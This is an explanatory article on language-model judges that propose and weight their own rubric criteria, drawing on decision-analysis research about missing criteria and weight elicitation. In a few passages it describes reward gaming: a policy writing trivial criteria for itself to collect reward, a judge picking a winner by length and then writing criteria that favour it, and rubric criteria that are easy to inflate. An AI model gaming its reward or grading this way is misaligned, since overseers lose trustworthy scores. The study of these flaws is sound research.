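# What goes wrong when AI judges invent and weigh their own grading criteria

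## How an AI judge turns its own criteria into one score

An AI judge is a large language model that grades a language model's answers or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to rank models and, increasingly, to train them through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that get a high reward, which here is the judge's score. The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it gives to a prompt is called a response.

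An AI judge can give a response a mark out of ten, but many judges use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet, often weighted by importance. Language models now write many of these rubrics, and the model that writes a rubric often applies it too. A single model may then decide which criteria matter, how much each one counts, whether the response meets it, and what the overall score should be. People go through the same steps when they choose between options on several criteria. Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) have studied such choices since the 1960s and have described in detail how these steps go wrong.

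### Why rubrics became rewards

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every response the policy produces. In mathematics and programming, a program can easily compute this score by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Nobody has such a check for whether medical advice is complete or whether an explanation suits the person who asked for it.

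The older way around this is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and estimates how good the response is. Usually people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict which they preferred, and the policy is then trained to score well on it. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a reward model scalar if it outputs only a number, and generative if it writes a critique from which a program extracts the number. A judge whose score is used in training is therefore a generative reward model. Some score each response separately, and others only pick the better of two.

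*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for scoring answers through a rubric. Reward models that learn from human preferences need many comparisons and tend to pick up surface features such as length and formatting. A rubric breaks "a good answer" into points that a judge can check one at a time. An answer key is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion and a weight of 1.

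Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about as many science prompts. They compared it with a copy trained on marks out of ten from a judge without a rubric. The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria from physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. The 7% figure is probably more reliable, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, while HealthBench grades by rubric and was scored by the same model that judged the training, gpt-4o-mini. Criteria written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of four generic ones, so a person or a model has to write a great many rubrics.

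### From criteria to a score

One of the medical rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should receive in the first four hours. Given a reference answer, GPT-4o proposed seven criteria. For instance, the response must recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the four hours, and it should explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. The last criterion is a "pitfall", which deducts a point if the response leaves out the risk of correcting too fast.

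Here an outside model, stronger than the policy, wrote the criteria before training began. *RankBuffer* (2026) does the same with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reads seven existing responses in order from best to worst and then writes three to five criteria per prompt. The judge can also write the criteria itself. In a baseline that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes, the judge reads only the prompt, writes four to seven questions that a grader can check independently, and then applies them to two responses. Other judges read the responses first and write criteria to fit them.

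The policy itself is a third candidate for writing the criteria, mainly because calls to a strong outside model cost money. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy takes over the writing from the outside model, trains on its own rubrics, and writes the next batch. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) also rewards the policy for meeting a rubric it wrote, in this case inside its own output. The paper warns that the policy could collect reward by setting itself a few trivial criteria, so the method adds a second reward for meeting a rubric that the policy did not write.

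The criteria then need weights, and papers disagree about how these are usually set. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) says rubric judges typically give each of the $K$ criteria the same weight, $1/K$. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) calls it natural to ask a language model for the weights directly, and proposes a separate "weighting model" that compares the criteria two at a time. Both cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which the model that wrote each rubric gave every criterion a number and a label. In their weighted-sum runs, the researchers ignored the numbers and assigned values to the labels by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls.

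In the acidosis rubric, that substitution makes the pitfall count for much more, even though the question and answers are the same. The model gave the essential criteria a weight of 5 and the pitfall a weight of −1, so falling into the pitfall subtracted a fifth of what meeting an essential criterion added. Under the hand-set values, it subtracts nine tenths.

To score a response, the judge decides whether it meets each criterion. The judge may be smaller and cheaper than the model that wrote the rubric; Gunjal and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of grading, recommend a separate call to the judge for every criterion, because a judge that scores everything at once can confuse one criterion with another or let a good impression on one raise its marks on the rest. This can take many calls; grading three research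 assistants on 65 questions with two judges took 5,586 separate decisions. Most criteria in these systems are either met or not met, though a toolkit can also allow graded levels, each with a value between 0 and 1.

Judges are fairly good at deciding whether a response meets a criterion, but far from perfect. On student answers in college chemistry, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that on HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 out of 1 for agreement with physicians' labels, compared with 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. Doctors also disagree with one another about whether a response meets a criterion, and the better judges fall within the range of that disagreement.

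The criterion scores then have to become one number. In additive aggregation, ordinary arithmetic does this and no model is involved:

$$S(y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $s_i(y)$ is the score of response $y$ on criterion $i$, usually 1 or 0, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a response that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty scores exactly 1. HealthBench and Autorubric both use this formula, and Autorubric also sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

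Gunjal and colleagues call the method explicit aggregation and divide by the sum of all the weights. The two versions give different scores only when some weights are negative. In the acidosis rubric, the model's positive weights sum to 22 and all its weights sum to 21, so a perfect response would score 22/21, or about 1.05, under their version. They avoid this problem in their experiments by phrasing the pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation") and giving them positive weights.

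Their other method, implicit aggregation, has the judge combine the criteria. The judge receives the response and the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to run from 0 to 1. The instructions tell it to "consider all rubrics holistically", and holistic aggregation is the plainer name. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives the method's advantage as needing only one call, where the additive method needs one per criterion. It also produced the stronger policy in *Rubrics as Rewards*. However, a holistic score can't be audited by recomputing it from its parts, as an additive score can, because its weights are words in a prompt that the judge may or may not follow.

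Many of these systems pass the score to an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model being trained writes several responses to one prompt (16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*), and GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with values above zero more likely and those with values below zero less likely.

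The divisor in the additive formula is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels out when GRPO rescales the group's scores. The policy therefore learns only from how each response's weighted sum compares with those of the other responses.

### Judges that write the criteria as they judge

Two systems from spring 2025 propose criteria, weigh them and score responses in a single piece of text. The first is DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues trained it to write a set of "principles" for the prompt and responses it is given, critique each response against them, and score each from 1 to 10. Without the principles, its average accuracy on several reward-model benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

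The system can also run many times on the same responses. It writes new principles for each run, and a program adds up the scores. With 32 runs, the average rose from 67.9% to 71.0%, and to 72.8% when a second model filtered out weak runs. The final score can thus combine up to 32 rubrics, which may differ in what they treat as important.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that compares two responses and picks the better one. The model first classifies the prompt as either reasoning, such as mathematics or code, or conversation. For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution. For a conversational prompt, it writes a rubric, assigns a weight to each item, justifies the criteria and weights, and then compares the responses and ends with A or B. This is holistic aggregation with the weights written out beforehand,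 because the model gives the verdict itself and no program adds up the weights. The largest versions averaged above 81% on three benchmarks of human preference and correctness, against 77.7% for GPT-4o.

During reinforcement learning, both systems earn reward only for the right final outcome. RM-R1 gets +1 if its verdict matches the label in the data and −1 if it does not. A judge trained this way could pick a winner by a cue such as length and then write criteria that favour it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured this by checking a judge's final verdict and its verdict on each criterion against evaluations derived from human feedback. Training on the final verdict alone raised final accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93%, but accuracy on the individual criteria, which are supposed to lead to that verdict, fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

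The proposed remedy, STEP-GRM, adds a small second model that evaluates one criterion at a time without access to the final verdict. The judge receives extra reward whenever its verdict on a criterion matches that model's. During training, reference rubrics also guide the criteria the judge writes. Accuracy on the criteria rose to 65.75%, and final accuracy to 76.68%. A language model turned the human comments into the reference evaluations, so these figures partly depend on how it interpreted the comments, but the gap between the two kinds of training is wide.

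DeepSeek went further than in its 2025 system and dropped scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It prepared training data with rubrics, and the policy now serves as its own judge, so one network learns to answer and to grade at the same time. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, also find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though companies often document the practice only in part.

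Agents can grade their own work without performing worse. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) studies agents that split a task into subtasks and grade each one against a fresh rubric. Before any training in rubric writing, the agents succeeded on 72.26% of tasks when the policy both wrote and applied the rubrics. They succeeded on 73.10% when the outside model Kimi did both, a difference within the noise between runs. After training, the self-grading policy, which has only 4 billion parameters, beat the Kimi version by 1.74 points. The researchers could check the rubrics against whether the agents succeeded at their tasks, but open-ended questions often have no clear success or failure to check against.

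### The same formula in decision analysis

Decision analysts use the additive formula to compare options such as power station sites, or treatments that a health service might pay for, when no option is best on every criterion. The UK Government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* gives officials nearly the same steps as a rubric judge follows. They score the options on each criterion, summarise the scores, assign weights to obtain a ranking, and then vary the inputs to see whether the ranking holds. Officials assign the weights after scoring, while AI systems usually fix them first.

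Adding up weighted scores is valid only under certain conditions. *Incorporating MCDA into HTA*, a paper on health technology assessment (the work of judging which treatments are worth their cost), names two: the criteria must not overlap, and the weight on one criterion must not depend on how an option performs on another. The additive formula is by far the most common in that field, and many applications break both conditions. *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment*, a review of the field's difficulties, cites seventeen studies that raised doubts of this kind about the additive model. Analysts in this field are trained in the method and often have months for a single decision, whereas an AI judge writes a rubric in seconds.

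Suppose a user asks what the capital of Australia is and why it was chosen. The judge proposes five criteria and weights them equally. Answer A names Canberra and explains at length how the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne led to the city's creation, in one dense and rather curt paragraph. Answer B says Sydney and gives hardly any reason, in tidy and cheerful prose.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
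|---|---|---|
| C1: names Canberra | 1 | 0 |
| C2: gives a detailed reason for the choice | 1 | 0 |
| C3: is clearly organised | 0 | 1 |
| C4: is easy to follow | 0 | 1 |
| C5: is friendly | 0 | 1 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.4 | 0.6 |

B, the wrong answer, gets the higher score. If these two answers were the whole group in GRPO, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.1, so A would get an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1, and training would push the policy towards answering Sydney. This happens even though each criterion is sensible on its own and the judge scored all ten cells correctly.

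A decision analyst would look for the fault in the weights first. Weights are badly elicited when nobody has tied them to what meeting each criterion is worth, and equal weights here count a friendly tone as much as the right city. The formula also assumes preferential independence, meaning that preferences over some criteria do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. That assumption fails in this rubric, because a detailed reason for the choice is worth little in an answer that names the wrong city. Scoring both C3 and C4 also risks double-counting, or giving credit more than once for the same merit, because a clearly organised answer is nearly always easy to follow.

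Rank reversal occurs when adding, removing or changing a third response switches the order of responses A and B, even though A and B have not changed. The additive formula cannot cause this as long as the criteria, the weights and the scores of A and B stay fixed. They may not stay fixed if the judge reads all the responses before it writes the rubric, because a third response may lead it to write a different rubric.

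## What a sound set of criteria needs, and what models propose

Decision analysts check a list of criteria before assigning weights, because no choice of weights can fix some faults in the list. One of them, Ralph Keeney, says the list should be complete, non-redundant, concise, measurable and understandable. The rubric for the question about Australia's capital falls short on all five.

A complete list covers everything that matters to the choice. This one is incomplete because C2 requires a detailed reason, but no criterion requires a true one. A non-redundant list credits each merit once, but C3 (clearly organised) and C4 (easy to follow) describe much the same merit. A concise list has no more criteria than it needs, and C5 (friendly) could probably be cut because the user only wanted a fact and its explanation. A criterion is measurable if a judge can check whether an answer meets it.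 This is easy for C1, but C2 doesn't specify how much detail is enough. A criterion is understandable if different judges interpret it the same way, but "friendly" might mean a warm greeting to one judge and ordinary politeness to another.

*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) gives a separate list of requirements for the measure attached to a single criterion. The measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Word count, for instance, is not a direct measure of how well an answer explains something.

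Bernard Roy, the French founder of a rival school of MCDA, stated the requirements as conditions that an analyst can test. He called a set of criteria a "coherent family" if it meets three of them:

- Exhaustive: if $s_i(a)=s_i(b)$ for every criterion $i$, there is no reason left to prefer $a$ to $b$.
- Monotone: if $a$ is at least as good as $b$ overall, it remains so when one of its scores rises and the others stay the same.
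- Non-redundant: dropping any one criterion would break one of the other two conditions.

The Canberra rubric is not exhaustive, because it gives the same score on all five criteria to Answer A and a hypothetical Answer D that is plainly worse. D names Canberra and has the same length and curt style as A, but it says the founders wanted the site for its deep natural harbour, when Canberra lies well inland. The rubric would stop being monotone if a judge that believed Sydney was the capital added the criterion "names Sydney", because meeting it makes an answer worse. If users care about good organisation only because it makes an answer easy to follow, C3 is redundant and can be removed.

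### What people leave out

Even people making decisions about their own lives find it hard to produce a complete set of criteria. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28 and matched these to the ones they had written. Any ticked objective without a match was one they had left out.

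On average, the 62 students who completed the task had thought of 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and missed 7.6. The missed objectives were often important. They made up an average of 4.0 of a student's top ten, and 71% of the students had missed at least one of their top five.

In a second study of 70 executive MBA students, 63 ranked their top ten objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. This time 35% had missed their most important objective, compared with 10% in the first study. In a third study, 28 students had a week to think about a summer internship they were about to choose, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed 7.9 of 14.8 objectives on average. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

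A decoy objective that the researchers added at the rating stage got only 2.9, which is evidence against the explanation that a long list simply tempts people to tick things. Keeney also saw the same pattern at Seagate Software, where he interviewed 12 executives about what the firm should aim for. He combined their answers into 39 objectives, which the group accepted as its own. The average executive had named 36% of them. The studies did not measure whether the omissions led to worse decisions.

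Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, attribute the omissions to people considering too narrow a range of objectives and not thinking deeply enough within that range. In their three experiments, people listed more objectives when they saw category names, or when someone warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Showing them sample objectives helped less.

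### Which faults the weights can repair

A criterion that is missing does more lasting damage than one that is irrelevant or points the wrong way. In the additive formula, a response affects the score only through its values $s_i$. Answers A and D have the same values, so

$$S(A)=S(D)=\frac{w_1+w_2}{w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4+w_5}$$

for any positive weights. If someone rewrites D in tidy, friendly prose, it meets all five criteria and beats A under every set of positive weights. A more elaborate formula can't tell A from the original D either, as long as the scores are all it has to work with. A holistic judge has a way out, because it reads the answers themselves and may notice that Canberra has no harbour, though nothing in the rubric tells it to look.

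Weights can, in principle, repair the other two faults. An irrelevant criterion, such as "gives Canberra's population", does no harm if its weight is zero. A criterion that points the wrong way, such as "names Sydney", can have a zero or negative weight. But setting these weights requires identifying the bad criteria, and a judge that could identify them would probably not have written them.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usefulness of a criterion by its "edge". When one of two responses is truly better and each criterion votes for one of them, a criterion's edge is the probability that it votes for the better response minus the probability that it votes for the worse one. The edge is positive for a useful criterion, zero for an irrelevant one and negative for one that points the wrong way.

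A simple calculation illustrates how adding bad criteria can reduce accuracy. If five criteria each favor the better response 70% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. Adding four irrelevant criteria that choose at random lowers this to 76%. If the four added criteria instead favor the better response only 30% of the time, it falls to 56%.

### Rubrics written from the prompt alone

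Shen and colleagues measured how rubrics affect a judge on two benchmarks of paired responses, with the better response in each pair labeled. JudgeBench has hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the label marks the correct response. The experiment used the 350 JudgeBench pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both responses. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has about 10,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the label marks the response the person preferred. In each run, the same model wrote the rubric and judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the label.

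| | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric after reading sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered both judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points, and on JudgeBench both scored below 50%. Irrelevant criteria would only have reduced the judges to guessing, at around 50%, so some of the criteria probably favored the worse response, unless ties between responses counted as errors. A model that can't solve a mathematics problem can still write criteria that require clear steps and a full explanation, and a wrong solution may well have both.

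GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are both from 2024 and far behind current models, so the size of the drop may be weak evidence about newer judges.

### How model-written rubrics compare with human ones

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested newer judges and added rubrics written by people. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing benchmarks and kept mainly those likely to mislead a judge, for instance because the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each judge then compared the responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. These are the accuracies of five of the seven judges, in percent:

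| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Here the judges' own rubrics helped, though usually only a little. The judges' age can't fully explain why this result differs from Shen and colleagues', because GPT-4o-mini gained too. The choice of pairs probably matters more. A judge without a rubric tends to wrongly favor the longer or better-looking response, and almost any checklist refocuses it on the task. The judges without a rubric also had to give their verdict without reasoning first, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

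Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, but more computation did not close it on these pairs. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57% no matter how many rubrics it wrote per prompt, up to 32. It reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric and 85.3% with eight. Sampling many rubrics averages out random errors, as it did for DeepSeek-GRM, but it can't supply a criterion the model never generates.

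Zhang and colleagues also matched the criteria from five rubric-writing methods against the human ones. The methods missed 46% to 74% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. The method that missed the fewest, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria chosen by people, similar to the category names that helped people list more objectives. Some unmatched criteria may still be relevant. The annotators may have overlooked them, as the MBA students overlooked half of their own objectives, and the reviewer kept only criteria on which there was consensus.

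Some of the failures reversed the verdict. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The model's rubric had no criterion about the missing rate. It checked the arithmetic instead, and its demand for a number wrongly favoured a response that assumed 3% over one that asked. On safety prompts, where the better response may be a refusal, Gemini-3-Flash was right on 25% to 29% of pairs with model-written rubrics, compared with about 90% with human ones.

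### A catalogue of defects

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) sort rubric faults into nine types in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They developed the list from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The examples here are for the Canberra question.

| Defect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words of praise with no standard attached | "Explains the choice well" |
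| Ungrounded verification | A factual check without the facts or a way to find them | "All dates are correct", with no dates given |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one criterion | "Names Canberra, explains why and is concise" |
| Missing criteria | A requirement that no criterion covers | Nothing about whether the reason is true |
| Rigid | A stricter demand than the prompt makes | "Gives the reason in exactly three sentences" |
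| Redundant | Two criteria for the same thing | "Clearly organised" and "easy to follow" |
| Hackable | A surface feature that is easy to inflate | "Mentions at least five dates" |
| Misaligned | The wrong goal or a false assumption | "Names Sydney" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points that offset failure on the main one | Friendliness counts as much as the right city |

Claude Opus 4.8 had trouble identifying such defects in a test by Aich and colleagues. They planted the first eight, one type at a time, in 60 expert-written rubrics and asked the model to name the defect or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier identified the planted defect 75.0% of the time from 17 measurements of each rubric, but it had the advantage of comparing every damaged rubric with the intact original.

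Of the 48 expert-written rubrics whose weights the researchers could check, 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential, by playing a panel of five experts, so the human experts were disagreeing with a model and may have been right.

Long rubrics may also contain many criteria that have little effect on accuracy. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CDRRM* that most rubrics in existing training data had at least seven criteria. They removed one to three criteria at random, with their attached reasoning, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy was 95.65% with the full rubrics and between 95.23% and 95.70% with the shortened ones.

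They conclude that many of the criteria are redundant. Irrelevant criteria would produce the same result, because removing one of them does no harm either. The experiments also build on *OpenRubrics* (2025), where a model writes the criteria from a chosen and a rejected response, and a filter removes rubrics that do not point to the chosen one. A single remaining criterion could therefore be enough for the reward model to identify the chosen response.

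### Reading responses before writing criteria

A defender of self-proposed rubrics can reply that a judge should see some responses before writing criteria. When GPT-4o first read eight sample responses to the prompt, its accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 55.6% to 66.8%. Reading the two responses being compared can also help. Liu, Yan and colleagues train a model to contrast them and write a short rubric based on their differences. Their larger system averages 88.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for the largest RM-R1 model they tested.

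In the other three cases that Shen and colleagues tested, rubrics based on sample responses did slightly worse than no rubric, so the benefit seen on JudgeBench is not general. Their full method does better. It splits any criterion that more than two of the eight samples meet, and removes near-duplicates and criteria that seem to favor worse responses. With equal weights, GPT-4o scored 70.0% on JudgeBench and 71.2% on PPE using this method, and weights that account for correlation between criteria added about three points.

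Much of that gain depended on which model wrote the samples. Half the samples came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. When GPT-4o wrote them all, the result fell from 70.0% to 57.4%, barely above the result with no rubric. On questions with a right answer, a good sample may show the rubric writer the answer. A developer using this method has to pay for extra responses to every prompt and needs a model that can already answer well.

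Reading responses also does not guarantee that the criteria favor the better ones. Shen and colleagues discard any criterion that prefers a response from the small Llama 3-8B to one from GPT-4o. They warn that this filter can fail when people want caution, brevity or a refusal, and advise turning it off in those cases.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses human preferences for the same purpose. A model extracts criteria from 1,000 pairs of responses and merges them into 20 that apply to many prompts. Some of these, such as length, separate many pairs but favour the preferred response only about half the time. After the researchers selected criteria that favoured the preferred response more often, average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. They compared the result with rubrics from five other automatic methods, and none was best on every measure. The smallest of their three judges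 did worse with the improved rubric than with no rubric.

A rubric called Auto-Rubric had the highest average accuracy in that comparison, 68.7%, though on one dataset only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical prompt. The judge gave its own verdict after reading the rubric, so it could ignore criteria that did not apply. A program that adds up scores cannot ignore them unless someone specifies which criteria to skip.

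Criteria written from responses can also fit those responses too closely. Shen and colleagues note that repeated splitting may produce criteria that track the samples' stylistic quirks. A judge that reads the responses first can also pick a winner and then write criteria that favor it, which is why the RubricBench annotators saw only the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that people do better the other way round. Bond and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Leon in which people who started from their values formed a more inclusive picture of a decision than people who started from the options. Starting from the options draws attention to how they differ, so a merit that all of them share may never come up. If every sample answer about Canberra gave a true reason, a rubric built only on their differences would not mention truth, and Answer D could still score as well as Answer A.

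## What a weight means, and how to obtain one

Once a judge has its criteria, it has to decide how much each one counts. In the additive formula, a weight determines how large a gain on one criterion makes up for a given loss on another, so nobody can tell whether a weight is right without knowing how large the gains and losses are. Most people would instead read a weight as a degree of importance, and give accuracy 0.7 and style 0.3 because accuracy matters more.

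### A rate of exchange

Suppose a judge scores two responses, X and Y, from 0 to 10 on accuracy and style. X gets 9 for accuracy and 2 for style, and Y gets 8 for accuracy and 9 for style.

$$S(X)=0.7\times 9+0.3\times 2=6.9,\qquad S(Y)=0.7\times 8+0.3\times 9=8.3$$

Y wins easily. At these weights, a point of accuracy is worth about 2.3 points of style (0.7/0.3), so X's one-point lead on accuracy doesn't make up for its seven-point deficit on style.

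Now suppose a program first rescales each criterion to the range that the two responses span, so that the lower score becomes 0 and the higher one becomes 1. X then has 1 for accuracy and 0 for style, Y has 0 and 1, and with the same weights X wins by 0.7 to 0.3. The responses and the importance of accuracy haven't changed, but the accuracy scale now covers one point instead of ten, and the style scale covers seven. Keeping the old weights therefore treats one point of accuracy as worth more than twice as much as seven points of style.

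Decision analysts call the improvement from the worst to the best level of a criterion, among the responses considered, its swing. If every scale runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, then $w_i$ is the value of the whole swing on criterion $i$, and $w_i/w_j$ is the rate at which one swing trades for another. When a scale is linear and its range shrinks from $R_i$ to $r_i$, the weight has to shrink in proportion:

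$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,r_i/R_i}{\sum_j w_j\,r_j/R_j}$$

For accuracy, 0.7 × 1/10 is 0.07, and for style, 0.3 × 7/10 is 0.21. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.75 for style. Y wins again, by 0.75 to 0.25. Both sets of weights express the same preferences, though accuracy looks more important in one and style in the other.

Yes-or-no criteria have the same problem, even though their scale always runs from 0 to 1. The swing is the difference between an answer that fails the criterion and one that meets it, and its size depends on how the criterion is worded. An answer can fail "is accurate" by getting one date wrong or by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, and no single weight suits both failures.

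### Asking about swings

Swing weighting obtains the weights by asking about these steps directly. For X and Y it goes as follows:

1. Describe a response at the worst level on every criterion, here 8 for accuracy and 2 for style.
2. Ask which criterion the person would most like to raise to its best level, and give that swing 100 points. Someone with the preferences above would raise style from 2 to 9.
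3. Ask how much each of the other swings is worth compared with that one. Raising accuracy from 8 to 9 is worth a third as much, or about 33 points.
4. Divide each number by the total of 133, which gives 0.75 for style and 0.25 for accuracy.

In a trade-off question, the person makes two responses equally good instead of assigning points. One response scores 9 for accuracy and 2 for style. The other scores 8 for accuracy, and the person fills in the style score that would make up the difference. Someone with the same preferences would say about 4.3. That is a rise of 2.3 points out of a possible 7, so a third of the style swing is worth the whole accuracy swing, and the weights are again 0.75 and 0.25.

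Yes-or-no criteria have no middle level to adjust, but people can still compare bundles of them. In the Canberra rubric, one could ask whether an answer that names the right city and fails every other criterion is better than a friendly, clear and well-organised answer that says Sydney. Anyone who says yes gives C1 more weight than C3, C4 and C5 combined. Equal weights violate that condition, and any positive weights that satisfy it put Answer A ahead of Answer B.

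### People adjust too little

People often state a criterion's weight without much regard to its range of outcomes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of outcomes on a criterion and checked whether its weight changed in proportion. With both methods they tested, people adjusted the weight less than the theory requires. The bias was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly.

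They also devised an index of how fully people adjust the weights, from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for full adjustment. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) lists values from 0.17 to 0.75 for their study, with a mean of 0.34.

How closely weights follow the range depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) tested three methods in two experiments. By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, compared with 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer's explanation is that weights follow the range more closely when the question makes people compare amounts of value across criteria.

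An adjustment of 0.62 can still lead to a bad choice, as an example of Monat's shows. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100 and the Cavalier $15,900, and the Accord is clearly better on everything else. Each scale runs from the worst car on offer to the best, so the $200 difference spans the whole price scale, and the Cavalier wins by 7.0 to 3.0. Full adjustment lowers the weight on price to 0.179, and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With an adjustment index of 0.62, the weight on price is 0.507, and the Cavalier still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

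People who ignore the range may still be answering a sensible question. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, only one of which found any sensitivity to range. That one used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which respondents could not relate to anything they knew. With a familiar criterion such as price, people probably have a usual range in mind and give a weight that suits it.

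Monat therefore recommends fixing the ends of every scale in advance, at the best and worst levels the person can imagine, and leaving the importance weights unchanged. A judge's marks out of ten could work this way if 0 and 10 meant the same thing for every response.

### When the judge's scores have unequal gaps

An AI judge can change how criteria trade off against each other even when the weights stay fixed. Some systems replace the judge's yes-or-no answer with a continuous score, calculated by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". These scores may fall near the extremes on some criteria and near the middle on others.

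Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure this as a gap, $\Delta_i$, which is the judge's average score for responses that really meet criterion $i$ minus its average score for those that don't. The criterion's real influence on the total is $w_i\Delta_i$.

Suppose a judge is unsure of the facts, and its accuracy scores average 0.6 for accurate responses and 0.4 for inaccurate ones, while its style scores are 0.95 for good style and 0.05 for bad. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and style 0.3, going from bad to good raises the total score by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 on accuracy and by 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 on style. Style therefore affects the total nearly twice as much as accuracy, although its weight is less than half as large.

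Rounding the scores to 1 or 0 does not remove the problem. For a yes-or-no verdict, the gap is the judge's pass rate on responses that meet the criterion minus its pass rate on responses that don't. Fan and colleagues measured this gap on PointRubric, a dataset that labels whether each response meets each criterion. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, the gap averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37.

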